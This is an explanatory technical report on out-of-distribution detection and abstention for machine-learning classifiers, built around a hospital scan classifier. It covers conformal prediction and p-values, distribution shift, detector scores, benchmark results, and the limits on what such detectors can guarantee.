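# Out-of-distribution detection and abstention as a way to keep statistical guarantees valid

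## Statistical guarantees and the inputs they do not cover

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike those in a machine-learning system's training and test data. Abstention means leaving an input unanswered. Engineers combine the two when a system has a measured error rate but will also receive inputs that the measurement did not cover. A detector flags the unfamiliar inputs, and the system either gives no answer or hands the case to a person. Engineers hope that the measured error rate will then hold for the answers the system does give. How far that hope is justified depends on what the measurement established.

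### A guarantee for a scan classifier

Suppose a hospital has a classifier that labels scans as "tumour" or "no tumour". The hospital tests it on labelled scans not used in training and concludes, with 95% confidence, that the classifier errs on at most 2% of scans like those tested.

Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) derives the bound behind such a conclusion by treating each test scan as the toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with some unknown probability, so the number of errors in m scans follows the binomial distribution. The upper bound is the largest error probability at which the observed number of errors, or fewer, would still occur at least 5% of the time. The arithmetic is simplest when the test produces no errors. A classifier with true error rate ε gets through m scans without a mistake with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is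 at most e^(−εm). Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ, the accepted risk of a misleading test, gives ε = ln(1/δ)/m. For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so 150 scans without an error support the claim that the error rate is at most 2%. With 1,000 test scans, the hospital can tolerate 12 errors and still make the same claim. It must choose the classifier before looking at the test scans; if it tries twenty versions on them and keeps the best, the calculation no longer applies.

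Write P for the reference distribution, the distribution of scans and correct answers from which the test data came. The guarantee then has one probability nested inside another:

Pr over test sets [ error rate under P ≤ 2% ] ≥ 95%

The 2% is a bound on the share of future scans that the classifier misreads. The 95% means that if the hospital repeated the test many times with fresh scans, the bound would be too low in at most one repetition in twenty. Neither figure is the probability that the classifier has read a particular patient's scan correctly. The 2% is also an average over everyone in P. If 2% of patients have a metal implant that blurs the image, the classifier can misread every one of their scans and still meet the guarantee, provided it makes no other mistakes.

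### Independent draws and exchangeability

The chance of m flawless scans is (1 − ε)^m only if the scans are independent, meaning that the result on one carries no information about the result on the next. Langford calls independent draws the only unverifiable assumption in the theory, and it fails easily in practice. For example, 150 image slices from ten patients are closer to ten independent draws than to 150. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, ran into this problem with a system that finds cars in laser scans of traffic. When they counted single frames as independent units, their two datasets were large enough to support some conclusions. But neighbouring frames resemble each other, and when they counted whole recordings instead, neither dataset had enough units to show that the system met any of the error limits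 they had set.

Some guarantees require only that the data points be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data points can be dependent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of two binary variables for which the outcomes (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8 and the outcomes (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8. Swapping the variables leaves these probabilities unchanged, but when the first variable is 0, the second is three times as likely to be 1 as 0.

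Exchangeability is all that conformal prediction requires. This method offers a second kind of guarantee: in place of a single answer it outputs a prediction set, a list of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 95%. That probability is the set coverage. The hospital holds back a calibration set of, for example, 99 labelled scans from P and computes for each a score of how badly the correct answer fits the model's output. The 95th smallest score becomes the threshold, and the prediction set for a new scan consists of every answer that scores no higher. If all 100 scans are exchangeable, the new scan's score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it falls among the lowest 95 with probability at least 95%. The quality of the model does not matter to this argument; a poor model merely yields sets too large to be useful. (The same ranking, applied to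 inputs without labels, gives the conformal p-value, a test of whether a new input comes from P at all.)

The 95% here is a single probability, averaged over the draw of both the calibration set and the new scan. Separating the two, as the 2% guarantee does, again requires independence. With independent draws and no tied scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the set coverage on future scans, given a particular calibration set, follows a Beta distribution. With 99 calibration scans, its mean is 95% and its standard deviation is about two percentage points; with 999 scans, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points. If the scans are exchangeable but not independent, coverage and error rates can vary far more. For example, one coin toss might decide whether a whole batch of scans comes from a broken scanner, on which the classifier always errs, or from a sound one, on which it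 never does. The batch is exchangeable, and each scan in it has an error probability of one half. But half of all tests would find no errors, and each of those would lead the hospital to certify an error rate of 2%, even though the rate in the next batch may well be higher.

### When the inputs in use are different

All of these statements are about P, but the scans that the system processes in use come from a deployment distribution, Q, which the test does not constrain. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that, with no assumption about how the two distributions differ, performance in use can be arbitrarily poor. It is therefore useful to ask what kind of difference there is between P and Q.

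Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes, but the rule linking each input to its correct answer stays the same. Castro and colleagues describe a prostate-scan dataset made up mostly of younger patients and a model that will serve an older population, whose prostates differ in size and appearance. A given image still warrants the same diagnosis, but the model's overall error rate can change. Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of patients under sixty and 6% of older patients. If P is 80% younger patients, the overall error rate is 2%; if Q is 30% younger patients, it is 4.5%. Someone who knows how much more common each input is under Q than under P (the density ratio, here 3.5 for the older group) can reweight the test results to recover the error rate under Q. Reweighting cannot account for kinds of patients that never occurred in P.

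Concept shift is a change in the rule that assigns labels to inputs. For example, a second hospital may grade lesions on a different scale and so give the same image a different label. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution to this without explicit assumptions about how the labelling changed, and note that the hospitals may have to relabel some of their data.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, but pure concept shift changes only how labels depend on them, so a monitor without access to labels cannot detect it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any such monitor computes a function of the inputs, and the distribution of that function cannot change if the input distribution stays the same. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When to Trust a PFN*. Their monitor examines batches of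 unlabelled inputs to a prior-fitted network, a pretrained model that classifies new cases after being given a set of labelled examples. They permuted the labels in ten datasets without deliberately changing the inputs. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points on nine of them, while the monitor's score for distinguishing shifted batches from unshifted ones stayed within 0.03 of its baseline, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one set of pathology images, the score was 0.55 both before and after a 91-point loss of accuracy. The tenth dataset is hardly a counterexample, since the sampling there had slightly changed the inputs.

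False alarms are also common. On seven datasets where the inputs shifted without serious harm to accuracy, the same monitor correctly gave no alarm only half of the time on average. Adding a check on the model's own confidence increased that to 83% but lowered detection of harmful shifts from 80% to 77%. So a change in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy, though it is often the only evidence available before the correct answers are known.

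Staff sometimes provide the first evidence of a problem. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused alerts from a widely used sepsis-warning model because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests the changed mix of patients as a possible cause, but adds that even accurate alerts can overwhelm a hospital short of resources. The episode does not show whether the model had become less accurate or the patients had simply become sicker.

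### Average-case and worst-case standards

An average-case standard requires a low expected loss over inputs from a stated distribution, so failures are acceptable if they are rare or mild enough. The hospital's 2% is an average-case standard. A worst-case standard requires acceptable behaviour on every input in a stated set, however improbable. A single bad input violates it, and that input's rarity is irrelevant if an adversary can search for it.

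The average-case standard is weak where a single failure can do great damage. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that training for average performance can fail to control the probability of rare, very harmful outputs, and that searching for bad inputs one at a time may never find them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that harmful outputs can be rare for a seemingly safe model and still be bound to occur at the scale of real deployment.

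Worst-case standards also have drawbacks. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that training against the worst small perturbation of each input lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and that some learning problems can be solved on average but not in this robust sense. It proposes requiring a correct answer on most perturbations of an input, for instance 99% of them, and ignoring the rest. This relaxes the requirement around each familiar input, but it does little for a scan from a patient unlike anyone in P, because the final score is still an average over the reference distribution.

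### Flagging and abstaining

Detection with abstention keeps the average-case guarantee for familiar inputs and does not extend it to unfamiliar ones. A novelty detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those that score above a threshold, which the hospital sets with calibration scans from P. The system abstains on flagged inputs. If it passes the case to a radiologist or another system, the abstention is called a deferral. The main attraction of this approach is that nobody has to know Q in advance.

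The detector's false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it lets through. The hospital can measure the false alarm rate before deployment using scans from P, but it cannot measure the miss rate this way because it has not yet collected the unfamiliar scans. It can guess what some of them will look like. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, for example, simulates a stream of images too poor in quality to have appeared in the original data, and notes that clinics may not routinely check image quality once a system is in use. But a detector that catches poor-quality images may still miss other kinds of unfamiliar scans.

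An invented example shows how a detector's false alarm and miss rates affect the final error. A classifier receives 10,000 scans and makes errors on 2% of the 9,000 familiar ones and 50% of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones, for a total of 680 mistakes. With a detector that has a 5% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, the system answers only 8,550 familiar scans and 200 unfamiliar ones. If the familiar scans it flags are no harder than the rest, it gets 271 answers wrong. The joint error, measured over all 10,000 scans, is 2.7%. The selective error, measured over the 8,750 answered scans, is 3.1%, and this is the quantity that later certificates bound. The detector has removed more than half of the mistakes, but the selective error is still above the 2% error rate on familiar scans.

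The answer rate is the share of inputs that the system answers, 87.5% in this case. Many papers call it "coverage", but the conformal literature uses that word for the probability that a prediction set contains the correct answer. The two quantities have little to do with each other. For example, a system that answers 90% of inputs may be wrong in half of its responses, and a system may respond to every input with 90% conformal coverage. From here on, this report calls the conformal quantity "set coverage".

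An error rate means little without an answer rate beside it, because a system can avoid all errors by never answering. Patel and Jung had to guard against this in their traffic study, where the system rejects uncertain detections to keep the share of wrong ones low. They count a frame with no accepted detections as free of error, so a strict enough threshold meets any limit. When they chose a threshold under one condition, such as clear weather, and applied it to another, such as rain, the thresholds that still met the per-frame limit also rejected most of the correct detections, so the vehicle's motion planner never received those real cars as input.

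## What makes a single input out of distribution

To measure a detector's miss rate, researchers must first decide which inputs are unfamiliar. That decision is hard because a distribution describes a process that produces many inputs, and a single scan contains no record of which process produced it. Researchers use at least four definitions, which give different answers for cases that any hospital could encounter.

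### Four definitions and four cases

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) defines an input as out of distribution if it lies outside the support of P, which is roughly the region where P can produce inputs. This definition is simple but hard to apply. A hospital has only a finite sample of scans, so it cannot tell where the support ends. And if scanner noise can in principle produce any pattern of pixels, the support contains every possible image and no scan lies outside it.

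An alternative definition uses density, which allows for degrees. An input is out of distribution if P rarely produces anything near it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) classify this as anomaly detection rather than out-of-distribution detection, because a rare input may still have come from P.

Most benchmarks for image classifiers instead treat an input as out of distribution if it shows a kind of object missing from the classifier's labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2024) describes this convention as standard. Under it, a known object in strange lighting still counts as in-distribution, because the classifier should be able to name it (*COOkeD*, 2025).

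One can also define an input as out of distribution if the model's answer to it is unreliable, since the detector's purpose is to catch such answers. Whether an input is out of distribution then depends on the model as well as the input, and retraining the model can change it.

| Case | Outside the support | Low density | New kind of object | Model unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known disease, new scanner | Yes, if the scanner leaves a mark that no scan from P could have | Probably | No | Only if the change disturbs the model |
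| New disease, usual scanner | Only if P could not have produced such an image | Not necessarily | Yes | Usually |
| Ordinary but ambiguous scan | No | Usually not | No | Yes |
| 200 near-copies of one ordinary scan | No | No | No | No |

The new scanner is a case of covariate shift. Li and colleagues argue that many users would rather have a model that handles such images well than a detector that flags them. This is awkward for a hospital that relies on its 2% bound, because the bound does not cover scans from the new machine, however well the model performs on them.

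A new disease may alter only a small patch of the image and so barely change the image's density under P. The label "no tumour" might even be correct and still mislead the doctor. The ambiguous scan, by contrast, came from P, so the 2% already includes errors on scans like it.

Each of the 200 near-copies looks ordinary on its own, but independent draws from P would practically never produce so many. A detector that scores one input at a time will therefore miss them, whatever score it uses, and only a test on the whole batch can find them.

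### Why high density does not mean familiar

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, write detection as a hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis is that the input came from P. How well any such test works depends on the alternative. Suppose a share π of inputs comes from some other source, U, and write p(x) and u(x) for the two densities at an input x. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x came from U are

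π/(1 − π) × u(x)/p(x)

An input's density p(x) under P does not by itself determine whether the input is out of distribution. For example, if P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and U is a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation, the inputs 2 and −2 have the same density under P, so a low-density test treats them alike. But the ratio of their densities under U and P, u(x)/p(x), is e^(2x − 2), which is about 7.4 at x = 2 and 0.0025 at x = −2. The input −2 is therefore about 400 times more likely under P than under U.

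A detector that uses the exact density of P ranks a random input from U as less familiar than a random input from P about 86% of the time. Li and colleagues point out that a deliberately wrong model of P, centred far to the left, does better. Its density ranks inputs by how far right they are, which is the best possible ordering here and is correct 92% of the time.

Density is more misleading in high dimensions. In a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, for example, each input is a list of 1,000 independent numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is proportional to e^(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the centre, so it is highest at the centre. But r² is a sum of 1,000 squares that each average 1, so it averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The distances therefore cluster around √1,000, or 31.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and fewer than one sample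 in 10^20 falls within 25 of the centre. This happens because a thin shell at distance r has a volume proportional to r^999, and until r reaches about 31.6, that growth in volume outweighs the fall in density.

So a low-density test accepts a list of 1,000 zeros, the input with the highest density under P, although P will never produce anything like it. The test can also fail on an entire source. If U is the same Gaussian with the standard deviation of each number cut by a fifth, its samples lie about 25.3 from the centre, and practically all of them have a higher density under P than P's own samples do.

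Early detectors used a generative model trained on familiar images to estimate p(x) and flagged images with a low estimate. In work from 2018 and 2019 that Li and colleagues cite, such models gave some unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones. The Gaussian example shows that this can happen even with a perfect model of P, and real models also have errors. Using a better model does not reliably solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained generative models of several sizes on photographs of faces and found that those that fit faces better were not consistently better at detecting photographs of other things.

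One fix is to flag densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. This catches the list of zeros but not a list with 31.6 in first place and zeros everywhere else, which has exactly the typical density yet is just as unlike a sample from P. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio of two likelihoods is the principled score, not merely a workaround. Unlike density, the ratio also stays the same if someone records pixel brightness on a different scale. But it requires some model of U.

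### How detectors score an input

Most current detectors for images reuse the classifier instead of modelling P. The classifier turns an image into a feature vector, often a thousand numbers or more, and then turns that vector into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all.

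Maximum softmax probability is the simplest score. Suppose a classifier with the labels "healthy", "benign growth" and "tumour" gives a scan the logits 5, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1, so the largest probability is 97.6%. The detector flags scans whose largest probability is low.

The energy score keeps information that softmax discards. In its basic form, it is minus the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by. Here the score is −5.02, and higher values indicate less familiar inputs. Suppose a second scan has logits that are each 4 lower, at 1, −3 and −4. Its largest probability is still 97.6%, because subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities. But its energy is −1.02, so an energy detector treats it as much less familiar. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) points out that some classes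 generally receive larger logits than others, so the energy partly reflects the class rather than the individual image.

Distance scores are computed from the feature vector. The Mahalanobis distance uses the average feature vector of each class and how far the features spread around it in each direction. The score of a new input is its distance to the closest class average, measured in units of that spread. A displacement of 5 counts as five units in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but as half a unit where it is 10.

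Nearest-neighbour scores don't use class averages. The detector stores the feature vectors of familiar inputs and measures how far a new vector lies from the closest of them, or from the k-th closest. This allows for familiar regions of any shape, but the detector may have to store and search a large number of vectors. Gursoy and Mansard give the number as 1.28 million for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

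### Two measures and the current results

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a score without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that the score ranks a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 86% and 92% in the bell-curve example were AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.92.

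The "false positive rate at 95%", or FPR@95, has two incompatible meanings. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and report the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. In this report's terms, that is the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. Gursoy and Mansard, like Novello and colleagues, set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar images and report the share of familiar images that are wrongly flagged. A hospital could set only the first threshold before deployment, because the second requires a sample of the unfamiliar inputs.

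Results vary widely with the test set. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on a strong ImageNet classifier and reported the best one for each set of unfamiliar images. The miss rate was 1.2% for plant photographs, 16.9% for NINCO, a hand-checked collection, and 65.0% for their own collection of 655 images. These figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, since a user could not pick the best detector for inputs before seeing them. Similar AUROCs can also come with quite different miss rates. The best AUROC was 0.842 for the 655 images and 0.833 for another large set, but the miss rates were 65.0% and 48.2%.

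The 655 images are out of distribution under some definitions but not others. They come from ImageNet's validation set, where the original annotators mislabeled them; one shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labeled "electric ray". Each shows something outside the 1,000 classes, so by the usual benchmark convention it is out of distribution. But the images make up about 1.3% of the validation set and came from the same collection process as the rest, so a perfect test of whether an input came from P would count them as in distribution.

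No detection score is best in every setting. Gursoy and Mansard compared 15 existing detectors on four ImageNet classifiers, and the highest average AUROC was 0.871. The detector SCALE ranked first on one classifier but scored only 0.67 on another. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network that differed only in their training. The kind of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of detector with training method explained another 21%. Training methods that raised accuracy above the standard baseline tended to make detection slightly worse.

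Benchmarks built on varied photographs may be a poor guide to out-of-distribution detection for a hospital's classifier, which receives only one kind of image. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested classifiers confined to a single domain. With features from a broader "teacher" network, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR@95 of 1.1% on images from other domains and 81.2% on new classes within the domain. For a hospital, an image from another domain could be a holiday photograph, and a new class could be a new disease. The paper calls the harder task of detecting new classes "largely unsolved".

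### The "wrong questions" critique

Li and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause. A classifier learns whatever separates its own classes, and its training doesn't require it to represent what distinguishes them from everything else. Feature scores therefore test whether an input's features are unusual, and logit scores test whether the classifier's prediction is uncertain, but neither tests whether the input came from P.

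In one experiment, a network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected them as out of distribution with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

In experiments on ImageNet, researchers separated two sources of error. They first trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, information that no real detector has. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar images, and the researchers call the remaining error irreducible. They then restricted the Mahalanobis score to the feature directions most useful for a given unfamiliar set, which raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set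 hurt performance on others, so an engineer cannot choose them without knowing which unfamiliar images the detector will encounter.

Logit scores made errors on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The classifier was unsure about ordinary ImageNet pictures that contain several objects, and the scores separated these from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. It was as confident about pictures of striped textures, which match no ImageNet class, as about familiar images. Across 14 models, logit scores had an average miss rate above 60%. A test on language is less convincing. A model trained on one collection of sentence pairs accepted over 95% of the pairs from another, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three labels, so accepting its pairs was correct by the benchmark convention.

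Two remedies helped only in part. Li and colleagues trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on a set of sample outliers. This improved detection on most benchmarks but cut accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance by more than 10%. They also added an "anything else" class to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of that class. The classifier put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the new class, but not hamsters and mice.

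Later work supports part of the critique and narrows the rest. Krumpl and colleagues tested whether detectors merely find inputs that the classifier gets wrong. This was largely true of maximum softmax probability, whose AUROC was 0.907 when unfamiliar images were compared with correctly classified familiar ones, but 0.677 when they were compared with misclassified familiar ones. But GRAM, a score based on feature statistics from many layers of the network, reached 0.897 in both comparisons. So some scores, but not all, conflate uncertain labels with unfamiliar inputs. *CORE* (2026) also treats confidence and familiarity separately. It splits the feature vector into a part that reflects confidence and a remainder that logit scores ignore, finds evidence of familiarity in the remainder, and combines the two for an average AUROC of 0.849.

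In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) responds to Li and colleagues and describes the two findings as complementary. Some apparent failures are mistakes in the benchmark. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, worse than guessing, because the "unfamiliar" class, memos, was in the training data. Removing the memos and retraining the model raised the AUROC to 0.911. But across 19 clean settings, a classifier trained with labelled unfamiliar examples separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector that lacked such examples matched it.

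The irreducible share of the gap varies by field. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, repeated the oracle test on five tasks. The oracle performed at chance on three of them, so the features held no usable signal. On the other two, it reached 0.60, about 0.08 above the average detector. A nonlinear oracle gave nearly the same results, which makes it less likely that the linear oracle understates what the features contain.

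The 655 mislabelled ImageNet images contain enough signal to be detected as out of distribution. Rozumnyi and colleagues used models that compare an image with written labels, and supplied a list of names for things outside the 1,000 classes. The best miss rate was about 51% when a language model had guessed the names, and 6% when the list gave the true names of the unfamiliar objects. This fits the critique well, because the features were good enough but the detector lacked advance knowledge of U.

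### Learning from familiar inputs alone

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask when that knowledge is indispensable. In their setting a learner receives samples from P only and must produce a rule that sorts inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. If a share α of inputs in use is unfamiliar, the rule's risk is

(1 − α) × false alarm rate + α × miss rate

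Detection is learnable for a family of pairs (P, U) if, for every pair, the learner can get within any chosen ε of the lowest possible risk, with any chosen probability below 1, given enough samples. Learnability is uniform if one sample size works for the whole family, and non-uniform if the sample size needed may depend on the pair.

If P and U can produce the same inputs, no rule can be free of error. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is still not learnable, even in the non-uniform sense, when P and U may be any two distributions with separate supports. Any finite sample leaves gaps, and a gap may contain inputs from P that have not come up yet or inputs from U. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension (the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way) guarantees learnability. But Garov and Chaudhuri find a family with a suitably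 adapted VC dimension of 1 for which detection is impossible.

Learning becomes possible again under stronger assumptions. Suppose every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from the support of P. A nearest-neighbour detector, which accepts everything within τ of a sample and flags the rest, then never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarm rate falls towards zero as the samples fill in the support. Learning is uniform if the support also has a bounded diameter.

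The number of samples needed can still be too large to collect. A cube with sides of length 10τ contains 10 cells of width τ in one dimension and 10^1,000 in 1,000 dimensions, and no dataset can cover a distribution that spreads over that many cells. Using a network's features instead of raw pixels makes the problem smaller, but then the distance of τ has to hold between features, which can fail, as it did for the network that confused dogs with cats.

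Detection is also learnable if the density of either P or U cannot change abruptly. Smoothness of P means that any place where its density is well above zero has a margin around it that also belongs to P, while smoothness of U prevents its probability from being concentrated in tiny gaps between samples. Under either assumption, a single sample size works for every pair of P and U if the support of P has a bounded diameter. In two or more dimensions, it is not enough to assume that the support of P is convex, so that everything between two familiar inputs is also familiar. Convexity is enough if P also has a density, but then no single sample size works for every pair.

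The separation assumption is a claim about inputs that the hospital has never seen, so no number of scans from P can confirm it.

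## The novelty detector's own guarantee and what distribution shift does to it

Calibration scans from P can be used to control how often a detector flags familiar scans, but not to predict how it will treat inputs unlike them. Conformal p-values provide this control by turning any detector's score into a test with a known false alarm rate. Like the classifier's 2% bound, that rate holds only if the familiar scans in use still come from P. A hospital that adds a detector to protect the classifier's guarantee therefore has a second guarantee that distribution shift can break.

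### The conformal p-value

Suppose the hospital has a trained detector that gives low scores to unfamiliar scans. (A score that runs the other way, such as a distance, only needs a minus sign.) The hospital also scores n calibration scans from P that played no part in the training. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define the p-value of a new scan as

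p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new score) / (n + 1)

The detector flags a scan if p is no larger than a chosen threshold. With 999 calibration scans and a threshold of 1%, the numerator of p can be at most 10 for a flagged scan, so the detector flags a scan when at most 9 calibration scores are equal to or lower than the scan's own score.

Suppose the new scan comes from P and is exchangeable with the calibration scans, and that no two scores are equal. As with prediction sets, its score is then equally likely to have any rank. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proves this by counting orderings. Of the 1,000! equally likely orderings of 1,000 scores, 999! put the new score at any given rank. The detector flags the scan if its score has one of the ten lowest ranks, so it flags a scan from P with probability 1%. Ties can only increase p and so make false alarms rarer.

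The numerator is always at least 1, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A hospital with fewer than 99 calibration scans therefore cannot flag any scan at the 1% level.

Again, the guarantee doesn't depend on how good the detector is. A detector that scored scans at random would also have a false alarm rate of 1%, but it would catch only 1% of unfamiliar scans. The guarantee does require a scoring rule that stays fixed once calibration begins. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) warn in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that several detectors in the Python library PyOD have no fixed scoring function after training, so their p-values are invalid.

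### Valid on average and valid for one calibration set

Like set coverage, the 1% false alarm rate is an average over calibration sets, but a hospital usually collects one set and keeps it. The detector then flags every scan that scores below the tenth-lowest calibration score, so its true false alarm rate depends on that score. For independent scans without ties, Bates and colleagues give the distribution of this rate as Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where n is the number of calibration scans, α is the threshold, and ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

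In the example, the false alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, which has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. If many hospitals followed the same procedure, about 7% would have a false alarm rate above 1.5%. The relative uncertainty is large because the rate depends on only ten calibration scores. With the same 999 scans and a 10% threshold, the standard deviation is less than a tenth of the rate.

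A hospital may want a guarantee for its own calibration set, in the same nested form as the classifier's 2% bound, that with 90% confidence this detector's false alarm rate is at most 1%. Bates and colleagues call this calibration-conditional validity. It requires independent scans and a stricter flagging rule. According to the Beta distribution, a detector that flags a scan only when at most 5 calibration scores are as low as the scan's, rather than at most 9, keeps its false alarm rate below 1% for about 93% of calibration sets, but it also misses more unfamiliar scans. Bates and colleagues derive corrections that hold for every threshold at once, and these are more conservative. With 1,000 calibration scans and 90% confidence, one of them raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046 and a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

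Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values of different scans depend on each other. If the calibration scores happen to be high, every new scan gets a lower p-value. The correlation between any two familiar scans is only 1/(n + 2), but its effect accumulates over a batch. Fisher's combination test, for example, sums −2 ln p over the batch and raises an alarm if the total is too large, so it can detect a batch in which every scan is slightly odd but none is odd enough to flag. Bates and colleagues prove that with three test scans for every calibration scan, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate raises a false alarm for 20.5% of large batches. The variance of the total is four times what it would be if the p-values were independent, so a cut-off intended to be 1.64 standard deviations above the mean is only 0.82 above it. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the error rate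 is at least 71.7%. A corrected formula restores the 5% rate, though again only on average over calibration sets.

### How many flags are correct

The chance that a scan is familiar depends on how common unfamiliar scans are as well as on its p-value, so a p-value of 1% does not mean a 1% chance that the scan is familiar. If 100 of 10,000 scans are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of them at a 5% false alarm rate flags 95 unfamiliar scans and 495 familiar ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct.

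The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are wrong. To control it for a batch of m inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k inputs. Many procedures of this kind fail when p-values depend on each other, but Bates and colleagues prove that this one keeps the false discovery rate at or below α with conformal p-values. Hennhöfer and colleagues tried it on Shuttle, a common test dataset, with a target rate of 20%. It caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its flags were wrong.

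The procedure needs a large calibration set when unfamiliar inputs are rare. With the same 10,000 scans, a target of 10% and 999 calibration scans, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The threshold k × 0.1/10,000 does not reach 0.001 until k is 100, so the procedure flags either at least 100 scans or none. About ten familiar scans will score below every calibration scan by chance, so roughly 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones would also have to score that low before the procedure flagged any. With 9,999 calibration scans, the minimum falls from 100 flags to 10.

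Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, need less data because they use every reference example for both training and calibration, whereas Bates and colleagues split the examples between the two tasks. One of their applications is finding malicious prompts among ordinary requests to a language model. The false discovery rate is still an average, so a particular batch can contain a much larger share of wrong flags. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives bounds on that share for the particular batch.

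Controlling false discoveries makes sense when each flag starts an expensive investigation, as in fraud detection. It is less suitable for deciding when a classifier should abstain. The rarer unfamiliar scans are, the more evidence the procedure needs to flag one, and the classifier answers on any unfamiliar scan it misses. The procedure also works on whole batches, while a hospital usually has to decide about one scan at a time. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the versions for single decisions are even more conservative.

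### Why the miss rate has no bound

None of these guarantees limits the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector lets through. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, state that no theoretical guarantee of detection is possible without prior information about the unfamiliar inputs. This is because the p-value compares a scan with scans from P, and some unfamiliar source may produce the same scores as P. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would miss 99% of the inputs from that source. The dogs in the previous section come close to this case, because a network could barely distinguish their features from those of cats. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves several impossibility theorems for detection and looks for practical conditions under which they do not apply.

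Using several scores makes such coincidences rarer, but how the detector combines them matters. Magesh and colleagues give an example with two independent scores that follow a standard normal distribution for familiar inputs. An unfamiliar source raises the average of one score by 1 and lowers the average of the other by 1. The sum of the scores keeps the same distribution, so a detector that uses it flags unfamiliar inputs no more often than familiar ones. Separate p-values for each score would reveal the change in at least one of them. Magesh and colleagues combine such p-values, with thresholds adjusted for their dependence, and prove that the false alarm rate holds for the calibration set in use. They also report consistently good detection across different kinds of unfamiliar images, but that result is experimental and applies only to the images tested.

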